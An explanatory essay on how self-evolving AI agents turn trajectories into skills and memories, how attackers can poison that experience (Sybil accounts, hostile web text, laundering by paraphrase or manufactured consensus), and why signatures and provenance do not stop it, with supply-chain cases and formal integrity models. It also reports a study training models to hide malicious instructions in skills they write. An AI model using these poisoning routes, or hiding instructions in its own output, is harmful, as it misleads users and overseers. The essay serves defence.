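# Why an AI agent's own writing can carry an attacker's influence, and whether requiring several independent sources prevents it

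## How agents turn experience into lasting instructions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening files or calling online services, and using each result to choose the next step. The model usually stays fixed after release. An agent that spends an hour finding the right way to query a company's database will therefore have to work it out again the next day, unless the answer is saved outside the model. Developers have begun to build agents that write notes, summaries and instruction files from past work, which later agents read and act on. A self-written artefact is a lasting text or program that an agent system produces and later relies on.

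The instructions an agent writes for itself pose a security problem because the agent's experience is full of other people's text, such as web pages, e-mails, error messages and requests from strangers who use the same system. An attacker who influences that experience can shape the resulting instructions without editing them directly. Checking who wrote the instructions doesn't reveal the attack, because the victim's own system wrote them. Researchers have poisoned such systems in experiments, and some have proposed blocking the attack by accepting a lesson only when several independent sources support it.

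### Trajectories, memories and skills

Agents derive lasting instructions from trajectories, each of which is the record of one task. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores the user's prompt, every action, all feedback (tool results, error messages, the user's replies) and the final response. It keeps the intermediate steps because most failures happen there. A wrongly formatted argument or two calls in the wrong order can make a task fail without leaving any sign in the final response.

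A memory store keeps such records, or short lessons from them, and fetches the ones that resemble the current task. A skill is a stored instruction file that explains when and how to do a type of task. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining memory as a mechanism for storage or context and a skill as the reusable product that a system derives from experience.

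A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and that several dozen products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

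*What are skills*, the introduction to the Agent Skills standard, divides the use of a skill into discovery, activation and execution. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. In Anthropic's products these go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the skill's whole instruction file, then follows it, opening other files or running scripts as needed. According to Anthropic's documentation, each skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens (fragments of words), so a user can install many skills.

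### Why a skill outranks a document

Language models receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, so their makers publish rules for which text takes priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user an authority level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order in the February 2025 version as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. A web page that an agent opens is untrusted data, so if it contains the sentence "delete the backups", the agent should treat that as information about the page and not as an instruction.

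A skill has much more authority. Li and colleagues find that the framework treats a skill's text as an operator-level directive, meaning one from whoever runs the agent, and that a single approval at installation makes this authority permanent. Yet in Anthropic's design the agent reads SKILL.md with the same kind of shell command it would use on any other file. The difference is that the system prompt has already listed it as a skill. *SkillGuard* (2026) calls the prevailing arrangement trust-based: the host program lists the skills, the model chooses whether to load one, and often no separate loader enforces anything.

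*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "activation authority" for a stored object's right to influence a later decision. This differs from permission to store the object, since a system may save a document for years without letting it serve as an instruction. Promotion is the step that grants this authority, turning experience into a lasting instruction or a memory that the agent may act on.

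The usual safety advice depends on where a skill came from. Anthropic recommends using skills only from trusted sources, "those you created yourself or obtained from Anthropic", and treating the rest like software to install. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) likewise classes a third-party skill as a software dependency that someone should read in full before use. This advice is sensible for skills from elsewhere, but it helps less with a skill that the user's own agent wrote overnight, which would seem to count as created by the user. Anthropic's engineers already suggest asking the agent to record its successes and mistakes in a skill, and they hope agents will eventually write and evaluate skills on their own.

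### SkillClaw: many users, one shared library

Ma and colleagues at Alibaba built SkillClaw so that people who each run their own agent don't have to rediscover the same fixes separately. During the day, the agents work as usual and upload their sessions. A language model summarizes each session in 8 to 15 sentences. The system then attaches a step-by-step trace, a list of the skills the agent used, a flag for tool errors and a rough quality score.

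Next the system groups the sessions by skill. All sessions that used the spreadsheet skill go together, whoever ran them, and sessions that used no skill form their own group. If the same skill works for one user and fails for another, comparing their sessions shows where the skill falls short.

Each group then goes to the evolver, the language model component that reads trajectories and writes or revises skills. It can refine the skill, create a new one for a recurring procedure that no skill covers, or skip the group because the evidence is weak. Under its prompt, it should treat the existing skill as the source of truth, leave alone whatever successful sessions support, and skip a group rather than guess. It should not change technical facts, such as the address of a service, unless the sessions clearly show that the fact has changed. The prompt's example is several sessions that fail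 with the old value and succeed with a new one, so a recurring pattern is enough to redirect every agent that uses the skill.

At night the system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day in users' idle environments, and a model compares the outcomes for success and stability. The system keeps the better version, and every agent has it by the next morning without any user doing or approving anything.

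Ma and colleagues tested the loop with eight simulated users over six days, on four task categories from a benchmark called WildClawBench. Scores rose in all four, for example from 22.73% to 34.55% in search and retrieval. The results are noisier than this steady rise suggests, because part of the retrieval gain and the entire rise from 24% to 32% in the safety category appeared after nights when no new skill text entered the library. The study shows that the loop runs, but it provides less evidence about how reliably the nightly test can tell a better skill from a luckier run.

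### Trace2Skill: separate analysts, merged in stages

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a skill written by a person or a weak draft written by a model. Rather than drawing on many users, it runs a fixed agent on a set of tasks with known correct answers. Each run produces a trajectory labeled as a success or a failure.

Successes and failures go to different analysts, which are language model agents. Each analyst sees a single trajectory and proposes a patch, a small edit to the skill. The success analyst reads its trajectory once and picks out habits worth keeping. The error analyst can open the files the agent produced, compare them with the correct answer, and test a fix before proposing a patch. If it cannot explain a failure, the system drops that case.

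In a comparison on 33 failures, a simpler analyst that read only the log tended to accept its error messages as the cause. It blamed parsing errors in 57% of the cases where the log contained such messages, compared with 14% for the analyst with access to the files.

In the last stage, a model merges up to 32 patches at a time into one and repeats this until a single patch remains, so about 70 patches take two rounds. The model's instructions are to remove duplicates, settle contradictions, and treat similar edits from separate patches as evidence of "a *systematic* property of the task". Common lessons therefore end up in the main file as general rules. Rare lessons may be dropped, but in one run the system moved them into 13 reference files, which an agent opens only when it needs them.

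On 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks, a mid-sized open model succeeded 27.67% of the time without a skill, 48.33% with Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill and 69.83% with the version that Trace2Skill had revised. When the model instead retrieved individual lessons from a memory store, it succeeded 56% of the time. The revised skill also raised a smaller model's success rate from 9.67% to 30.83%, though that model had played no part in writing it. Developers therefore have good reason to condense lessons into a skill, and the result is easy to share because it is an ordinary file.

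### The general form

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, write one cycle of such a system as

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \oplus E(F(T_t), S_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the skill bank, the collection of skills in force at cycle $t$, and $T_t$ is the pool of trajectories available in that cycle. $F$ filters the pool or routes its parts to different places. The evolver, $E$, uses the filtered trajectories and the current skills to produce changes, and $\oplus$ applies those changes to the old bank to give the next one, $S_{t+1}$.

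| Symbol | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| $S_t$ | Library shared by all users | One skill folder |
| $T_t$ | Sessions from all users | Labelled runs on a set of tasks |
| $F$ | Grouping by skill, with an optional quality check | Split into successes and failures |
| $E$ | One agent that refines, creates or skips | Analysts, then merging in stages |
| $\oplus$ | Nightly test, then copying to every agent | Automatic format checks, then editing the folder |

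### One spreadsheet lesson

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a column of totals to a workbook. The agent writes the formulas with openpyxl, a common programming library, saves the file and reports that the task is done. But openpyxl stores a formula as text, so anyone who reads the cell's value finds nothing until a program calculates it. Leaving formulas uncalculated was the most common mistake in the run that Ni and colleagues examined.

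In Trace2Skill, the failed trajectory goes to an error analyst, which can open the workbook, find the empty cells, run recalc.py to evaluate the formulas, and confirm that the totals now match. The analyst then proposes a patch with this lesson. Analysts working on other tasks reach the same conclusion, and 55.1% of the 323 patches in that run cited recalculating and checking the result. The model that merges the patches put the lesson in the main file under the heading "CRITICAL WARNING", with the words "you MUST run recalc.py before considering the task complete".

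In SkillClaw, the same lesson would start in several users' sessions. These would be collected in the spreadsheet group and passed to the evolver as a recurring failure. If the lesson passed that night's test, every user would receive it, including people whose agents had never made the mistake.

The lesson is true and useful, but it began as an observation about one workbook and became an instruction for all of them. The checks along the way test whether the advice improves the result. Chen, Feng and colleagues object to relying on such checks alone, because local success is evidence that an update is useful but does not authorize its wider reuse. Advice that corrects the totals but also does something the user would never want could pass a test that checks only the totals.

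### Where an outsider's text gets in

Poisoning means planting material that a system will learn from or store, so as to change its later behaviour. Chen, Jiang and colleagues study an attacker who can read public skills and contribute some trajectories, but cannot see the private pool or edit the skill bank. Such an attacker can therefore influence the system only through $T_t$.

The simplest way to attack SkillClaw is as an ordinary user, because every user's prompts and replies go into the pool. One person may also hold many accounts. Sybil identities are accounts or agents that look separate but are run by one party. In a system that rewards recurrence, they are an obvious way to make one opinion look like several.

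An honest user's session can also contain hostile text, because the trajectory includes what the agent read, such as a web page, a shared document or a tool's output. In that case, the attacker doesn't need an account. *Authoring Agent Skills* adds that skills that fetch outside content are a particular worry, because that content can change after someone has approved the skill.

Trace2Skill is less exposed to strangers, but an attacker could still influence what it learns. Chen, Jiang and colleagues list three possible routes: contributors to the task collection, tampered usage records, and outside environments whose responses end up in the traces. The error analyst also checks its fixes against the supplied solution, so anyone who could alter that solution could get a wrong lesson confirmed as right.

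The remaining input is the old skill bank. Text already in a skill has an advantage because SkillClaw treats the current version as the source of truth. That text also shapes the sessions that later become evidence, so evidence in the next cycle might seem to support a planted habit. Chen, Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility but stopped their experiments after one cycle.

To trace a bad instruction back to where it entered, defenders need provenance, a record of who or what produced an artefact, from which inputs and by which steps. An origin check tests only whether the party named on an artefact produced it, not which inputs that party used. A poisoned skill passes this check because the authorised evolver did write it.

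SkillClaw keeps part of the fuller record. For each revision, the evolver must save the old version and an evidence file listing the sessions behind the change, their scores and the reasons for the edit. However, the published description of the session files includes fields for the session, task, skills and scores, but none for the user. A maintainer could learn from this record that three sessions supported an edit, but not whether they came from three different people.

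## What proof of origin shows, and the cases of signed malicious software

A poisoned skill correctly passes an origin check, because the victim's own evolver wrote it. In August 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues wrote that "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." Their argument for this has four premises.

1. An origin check on an artefact establishes who produced it.
2. What a learning system writes depends on the experience it learns from.
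3. Outsiders can influence some of that experience.
4. By doing so, an outsider can lead the system to write something that serves the outsider's aim.

It follows that an artefact can be genuine and still serve an outsider's aim.

An origin check identifies only a producer, almost by definition. A system's lessons clearly depend on its experience, since otherwise it wouldn't be learning. Outsiders can influence that experience in some deployments, such as SkillClaw, where every user contributes sessions. The argument fails for an agent that learns only from its owner's own files and never opens anything a stranger wrote. An evolver might discard planted lessons as noise, so experiments are needed to show that an outsider's influence can survive into the finished text. In experiments by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, the planted behaviour usually got through.

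The conclusion doesn't establish how often attacks happen, and checking origin still has many uses. But the fact that a team's own system wrote a skill is no reason to skip the inspection that a stranger's skill would get.

A defender might object that this describes too simple a check. Engineers can record much more about a piece of software than its producer's name, including its source code, the machine that built it and the steps in between.

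### What a software attestation certifies

To create a digital signature, a publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, because changing a single character makes the check fail. The signature doesn't show how the publisher made the file.

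An attestation is a signed statement that supplies some of this information, such as which build service produced the file and from which version of the source code. The in-toto system, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, extends the idea to a whole production chain. A project's owner signs a plan, called a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. The steps might be fetching the source code, compiling it into a runnable program and packaging the result, each done by a different party. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The user's computer then checks that an authorised party signed every record and that the files leaving one step match the files entering the next. If someone swaps a file between compiling and packaging, the hashes don't match.

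This is a strong guarantee that the steps in the chain were followed, but it gives little assurance that the code entering the chain is safe, because authorised people can perform every planned step correctly on malicious code.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades the protection a build record offers. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels, each of which adds to the one before:

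| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

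At L2, the platform signs the record, but a developer who can interfere with the build can still compromise it. At L3, users trust the platform instead of each developer. Even then, SLSA (2026) explains in an analysis of a recent attack, the guarantee covers only whether the platform faithfully turned source code into a package, not whether the source code was malicious.

Several of the recent cases involve npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, where the project's code is stored, and which workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs, may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a credential that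 expires within minutes. Maintainers no longer need a long-lived password that a thief could use for months. A package published this way can carry a provenance attestation that lists its repository and workflow.

### Genuine signatures on malicious software

Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic case in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into a runnable program, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added both this trick and the password trick to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete every trace from the source, and the tricks would survive each time someone recompiled the compiler.

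A signature would not have helped in Thompson's example. An attestation on the login program would truthfully have recorded that the standard compiler produced it from the published source. The fault was in the compiler, which people who read the source treated as a neutral tool. A language model that writes skills is in a similar position to the compiler. In *SYNCHAIN*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide malicious instructions in the skills they write during harmless tasks. An attacker can also act without changing the model, by poisoning the experience it draws on when writing skills.

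In 2020 SolarWinds, an American software company, sent customers updates to its network-monitoring program, Orion, that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for intruders. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The intruders had installed a program on the company's build system that replaced one source file with an altered copy whenever a build of Orion started, then restored the original afterwards. Developers who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. The updates carried valid signatures, which correctly showed that SolarWinds had released them, but the company had signed them after the backdoor was inserted during the build.

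The backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include, came from someone authorized to publish its releases. An account named Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. Meanwhile, other accounts, which nobody has tied to real people, pressed the original maintainer to accept more help. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with hidden code that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

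The signatures on those releases correctly showed that a maintainer of xz had published them, but the project had wrongly trusted that maintainer. A build attestation might have helped a little. Most of the malicious code was disguised in test files in the public repository, but the script that activated it appeared only in the release archives, so comparing the archives with the repository would have exposed the difference. Jia Tan could have avoided detection by that check by putting the script in the repository too.

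The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on May 11, 2026 went through a pipeline that did produce attestations. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change whose code placed altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later workflows reuse. The genuine release workflow later loaded those files, and the attacker's code read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish to npm. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published in about six minutes. The malware stole credentials, copied itself into other packages that each victim maintained, and republished them. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

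Every attestation on the TanStack packages listed the correct builder, repository and workflow, but the separation between builds had failed. Several reports described the attestations as Level 3, but the SLSA project points out that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have stopped the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its point follows from the published requirements, which forbid one build from planting entries in another's cache. It also concedes that the standard does not cover the misconfigured workflow that let the attacker in.

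A few weeks later, attackers published malicious packages in the name of Red Hat, a large Linux company. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), they took over a GitHub account through a malicious code editor extension, used it to push unauthorised changes, and compromised 32 packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reports 96 malicious versions, all with valid npm provenance. The attackers had created short-lived branches (side copies of a project's code) and rewritten the trusted workflow on each. npm accepted the rewritten workflows because permission to publish depended on the repository and the workflow's filename, not on the branch.

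BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* adds that the attackers never touched the protections on the project's main branch. Red Hat's bulletin doesn't discuss attestations, so the evidence about them comes from these two security companies. The attestation was again accurate, since a workflow with the right name in the right repository had built the package. The attack worked because an account had been stolen and npm's rule was loose.

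*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another malicious package with valid provenance that September. Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, reports that some packages from a worm called ChainDrop also had valid provenance because the authorised build system had produced them.

In one respect, skill poisoning is harder to stop than the attacks in these cases. The attackers of TanStack, Red Hat and SolarWinds all broke a rule, by exploiting a misconfigured workflow, taking over an account or breaking into a build system. Someone who poisons SkillClaw as an ordinary user may break no technical rule, because users are meant to contribute sessions. The Level 3 remedy for TanStack, stopping earlier runs from influencing later ones, isn't available either, because that influence is the purpose of a learning system.

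### Whether a complete record of inputs would solve the problem

Many of these attacks depended on something that people had not taken into account, such as Thompson's compiler, the swapped source file at SolarWinds or TanStack's cache. Recording every input may not be enough to prevent such attacks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues want a much fuller record for skills, including the trajectories that support a change and those that contradict it, the groups of contributors behind those trajectories, the version of the evolver, and the exact edit. They want this record to travel with each update so that a maintainer sees more than tidy prose.

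Such a record would be worth having, but someone would still have to judge what it contains. Suppose an evolver read thirty sessions, three of which an attacker had written to look like ordinary work. A complete record would list all thirty without marking those three. SLSA makes the same distinction for software, where provenance is evidence of what happened and a separate policy decides whether that was acceptable. In the TanStack case, even a policy that required the expected builder would have let the packages through.

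A skill is also harder to trace back to its inputs than a program is. An engineer who suspects a source file can remove it, compile again and see what changes. An evolver reads many sessions together, and a list of those sessions doesn't show which one led to a given sentence. A maintainer could rerun the evolver without the suspect sessions, but its wording may vary between runs anyway, so one comparison would be weak evidence. The sessions also have inputs of their own, and a session may accurately record a web page that an attacker wrote.

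If the record is complete, a policy of promoting a lesson only when every input came from a trusted party would block an outside attacker. It would also exclude everything outsiders contribute, which may be most of a shared library's value. A less strict policy needs a rule for when material from untrusted sources may gain trust, and researchers have proposed several formal rules.

### Whether a separate validator should sign

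Another proposal is to have a separate party inspect the skill and sign it only if it passes, instead of relying on the producer's signature. An evolver that attests to its own skill is vouching for its own work. Software already has a format for independent checks, called a verification summary attestation. A trusted verifier examines several kinds of evidence about a package, such as its build record, code reviews and vulnerability scans, and publishes one signed verdict. Users then check the verdict instead of repeating the work.

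This is an improvement, because the signature now covers a judgement about quality as well as the skill's origin. But the argument's first premise still applies, now to the validator. A validator's signature establishes that it approved the skill, and its approval depends on what it examined. If it reads the same poisoned sessions as the evolver, it may reach the same mistaken conclusion. If it only runs the skill on ordinary tasks, it can miss a planted instruction that sits beside good advice, as SkillClaw's nightly test can. Researchers have begun to measure how much a separate validator helps when agents rewrite what they have read.

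A validator also has to be out of the attacker's reach. LiteLLM, a widely used program for calling language models from many companies, suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) credits the clean release that followed to a rebuilt release process. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the company put validation and release in separate repositories, ran security scans in isolated environments and adopted trusted publishing. But on October 21, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious" new version (LiteLLM, 2026).

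Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives the company's early description of how this happened. The attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change the pipeline and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete workflow records that investigators would have wanted. The company believed that the attacker had found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of one internal system, which was open to the public internet. LiteLLM later said that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so the details are uncertain. A second signature helps only to the extent that whatever compromises the first signer does not also compromise the second. If the early description is right, the separate approval added little protection because one set of logs gave access to both accounts.

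### Rebuilding a program and rebuilding a lesson

Independent parties, whom SLSA calls rebuilders, can check a software producer without trusting any signature by compiling the same source code on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same file, anyone can compare the results. A reproducible build of Orion on a clean machine would have differed from the one SolarWinds signed.

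Thompson's trick survives a rebuild with the same altered compiler, but David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 how to detect it with a different one. In his method, diverse double-compiling, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source specifies, although its machine code will differ from the suspect's. The tester then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect is clean and the compilation is deterministic, the final file should match the suspect bit for bit. A match means the suspect contains nothing that its source doesn't account for, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick.

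The method works because a compiler's source code determines what the finished program should do, and because a computer can compare two files exactly. Neither condition holds when a language model condenses sessions into a skill. Thirty sessions don't determine one correct lesson. The same model can also give different outputs for the same inputs, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*. A second run that nobody has tampered with may well produce different text, and someone then has to judge whether the differences matter.

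Engineers could fix every setting and the hardware so that a second run reproduced the skill exactly. This would confirm that the evolver produced the text from those sessions, but the planted lesson would appear in both copies, because the attacker changed only the sessions.

Using a different model for the second run doesn't fully solve this either. Wheeler's second compiler can expose a fault in the first because the source they share is clean, whereas a poisoned skill puts the fault in the material both models read. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tried six models as evolvers, and each wrote planted behaviour into skills in most trials. The rates varied, so disagreement between models might catch some attacks, but agreement would be poor evidence that a lesson is sound.

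A maintainer could test the lesson by checking whether other people's agents learn the same thing from similar tasks, without access to the original sessions. A diversity gate is meant to provide this kind of evidence by requiring support from several contributors. Its value depends on whether those contributors are really different people who observed different things.

### What origin checks still do well

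Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about the JavaScript system Node.js, judges provenance more harshly than the SLSA project does. It argues that after an attacker has taken over a maintainer's identity, provenance is "worse than useless" because it makes a malicious package look credible. The blog recommends waiting some time before installing any new release. That is good advice when others are likely to notice a problem in the meantime, as they did with LiteLLM, whose malicious version stayed on the Python package registry for less than two hours. The blog's criticism applies to people who treat a valid signature as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show that the signature is useless for other purposes.

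Origin checks are good at exposing forgery. An attacker can register a package with a name like a well-known one, but cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository without first compromising something. The equivalent attack on an agent is to drop a file into its skill folder or upload one in the evolver's name. This attack fails if the evolver signs each skill and the agent rejects any skill without that signature. Checking the signature also reveals whether a genuine skill was edited after signing.

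The contents of the record can reveal an attack even when the record is valid. Bloom Security, a research company, found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns to it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, an outsider could register the old name and publish the package, which left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover. GitHub has since shipped fixes. A release published through this flaw would have carried a valid attestation that pointed to the attacker's repository. In the LiteLLM attack, according to Help Net Security, build records for the project's container image listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, when the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. A program that checks only whether a valid record exists would miss both clues.

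Finally, provenance helps people clean up after an attack. The TanStack advisory lists the affected versions, the two workflow runs that published them, the six-minute window and, for most packages, the date of the last safe release. From this, users could work out whether they had installed a malicious version and which credentials to replace. The record must be kept where the attacker can't erase it, as the deleted workflow logs at LiteLLM illustrate.

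A maintainer who discovers that a contributor was an attacker could use the same kind of record to find every skill based on that contributor's sessions. Withdrawing those skills might not be enough, because honest users' newer sessions may already repeat the planted advice.

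## Formal models of when stored information may be trusted

Even with a record of where a skill came from, an agent needs rules for what it may do with the skill. Computer scientists began writing such rules about fifty years ago, for programs that exchanged files rather than notes and skills. The danger was similar, since a trusted program could read corrupted data and then spread the corruption under its own name.

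### Integrity rules for ordinary programs

In the 1970s most work on secure military computers aimed to stop secrets from leaking. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE for the US Air Force, addressed tampering instead. Biba described a database of transport routes that anyone may read but logistics programs depend on in an emergency. Secrecy levels can't protect the database from tampering, because it isn't secret. He proposed integrity levels. A file's level depends on how much damage tampering could do, and a program's level depends on how far the system trusts its user.

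Biba distinguished direct sabotage, in which an attacker alters a file, from indirect sabotage, in which a program does the damage by using data that an attacker has contaminated. He compared the first to an attack with a knife and the second to poison hidden in food. To detect indirect sabotage, a system needs a record of where the data first came from and what path it took.

His best-known rule forbids a program to read anything below its own level or write anything above it. A milder rule, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read whatever it likes but lowers its level to that of the worst thing it has read. If $il(s)$ is the level of program $s$ and $il(o)$ the level of file $o$, then after $s$ reads $o$

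$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\, il(o))$$

and the program may change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that when information passes through any chain of programs and files under this policy, the last file's level can't be higher than the first's. An agent under this policy would fall to the level of the worst web page it had opened. Everything it wrote afterwards would stay at or below that level, however well it had reworded the page.

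Dorothy Denning had published a more general form in 1976, in "A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow". In her model, any two labels have a combined label at least as restrictive as either, and a result computed from several inputs takes the combined label of all of them. If the labels stand for trust, the sum of a trusted number and an untrusted number is untrusted.

Under these rules alone, trust can only fall. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson instead described two practices that businesses use to prevent fraud and keep records reliable even though fallible people handle them. Staff may change records only through approved procedures, and no single person may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment, so an employee would need accomplices to have the company pay for goods that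 never arrived. This separation of duty fails if one employee secretly holds all three posts, and an attacker with several Sybil identities can defeat a diversity gate in the same way.

Programs that track information flow also need exceptions. A login program has to reveal whether a password was right and act on a guess typed by a stranger. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) studied how attackers exploit two kinds of exception: declassification, which releases secret information, and endorsement, which treats information as more trustworthy than the material that influenced it.

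Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the rules let him compute with it, so he submits her bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid as genuine, opens both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. They compare this with malleable encryption, in which an outsider can turn one encrypted message into a related one. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. They combine it with an existing rule, robust declassification, which stops attackers from influencing what a program releases. They call the combination nonmalleable information flow and prove that a small programming language enforces it.

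### Louck's model of an agent's memory

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, carries these ideas over to agents that remember things between sessions. A monitor, meaning a program outside the language model, records the origin of each memory when the agent stores it. The origin can be the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Material from the user or a trusted tool may drive a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data out. The agent's own notes may inform its answers, and untrusted material may do neither. For the formal model Louck reduces this to three labels in order of trust:

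$$\text{untrusted} \sqsubset \text{agent} \sqsubset \text{trusted}$$

A defence $D$ gives each memory $x$ one of these labels. The defence is malleable if an attacker has some sequence of transformations $\tau$ that raises the label without a trusted party's consent:

$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

It is non-malleable if no such sequence raises the label of any memory. Louck considers three transformations and calls their use laundering.

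An attacker can exploit the agent's own summaries. When the agent reads a web page and saves the point in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own thinking and doesn't link back to the page.

An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat outside text. A company's document search may be reliable software, but it will return whatever a stranger put in an uploaded file.

Finally, an attacker can manufacture agreement by planting the same claim in several places, so that a system which looks for consensus finds one.

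Louck's defence gives a derived item, such as a summary the agent writes, the label of its least trusted source. When the monitor can't see inside a tool, it treats the output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every input to the call was trusted. Agreement among untrusted items doesn't make them trusted. An untrusted item can drive a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted principals confirm its value, or if the user approves that action. A principal here is a person, program or organisation that can hold authority, such as a company's supplier register or its bank.

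Louck describes this as a direct application of nonmalleable information flow, but it matches only loosely. Transparent endorsement, as Cecchetti and colleagues define it, prevents a system from endorsing information that its source could not read. The owner of a malicious web page can read the page, so this condition wouldn't stop a system from endorsing it. Louck uses the term for a different requirement, that only a trusted principal may raise an item's trust. That requirement is sensible, but it is closer to Clark and Wilson's work than to Cecchetti and colleagues' 2017 work.

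### A payment detail from a web page

When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor applies this rule:

1. Find the value that matters, such as the account that will receive a payment.
2. If no untrusted memory supplied that value, allow the action.
3. If at least two independent trusted principals confirm the value, allow the action.
4. If the user has just approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
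5. Otherwise refuse.

Suppose an agent is researching one of its user's suppliers and opens a page with a claim that the supplier has changed its bank account. The agent saves a note: "Supplier's new account ends in 4417." Three weeks later, the user asks it to pay the supplier's invoice. The agent finds the note and proposes a payment to that account.

A filter that reads the note detects only an ordinary business fact. A lineage tracker, which follows links from each memory back to its sources, finds no link because the rewriting removed it. If the tracker treats items with unclear history as trusted, the payment goes through.

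Under Louck's rule, the note still carries the page's untrusted label. The company's supplier register lists a different account and the bank has no record of a change, so no trusted source confirms the new account and the monitor blocks the payment. The agent can then ask the user, whose approval would cover only one payment, made with this tool to this account for this amount, so an attacker can't obtain approval for one account and then substitute another. If the supplier really had changed its account, the register and the bank would both list the new number, and the payment would need no approval.

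Adding "bank-confirmed" to a malicious page doesn't help an attacker, because the monitor checks where a confirmation came from and ignores what the content claims about itself. The payment could still go through if the user approves a plausible account number without checking it, or if a clerk has already updated the register from the same web page. Louck says that confirming parties must not share an upstream source, but the monitor can enforce this only if someone has entered the connection into it.

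### What Louck proved

Louck wrote the system in TLA+, a language for describing software as a set of states and steps, and ran a checker that visits every state the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. Its security condition is that no untrusted item may authorise a consequential action without either enough independent trusted confirmations or a fresh approval from the user. Louck states three theorems about this model:

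1. Any gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a link that laundering can remove, is malleable and permits a violation. The checker's example takes three steps: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. If the monitor doesn't record origins at the time of writing, a violation is reachable, so recording them is necessary.
3. A gate that ties authority to origin, and raises it only through the confirmations or the approval described above, is non-malleable and satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

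The claim about content-based gates is too strong if read literally, because a gate that refuses everything is trivially a function of content and never lets an attack through. The necessity claim has a similar gap, because a gate that asked the user to approve every consequential action would meet the condition without recording any origins. Both theorems make sense for gates that let some actions proceed without user approval, which are the gates people want.

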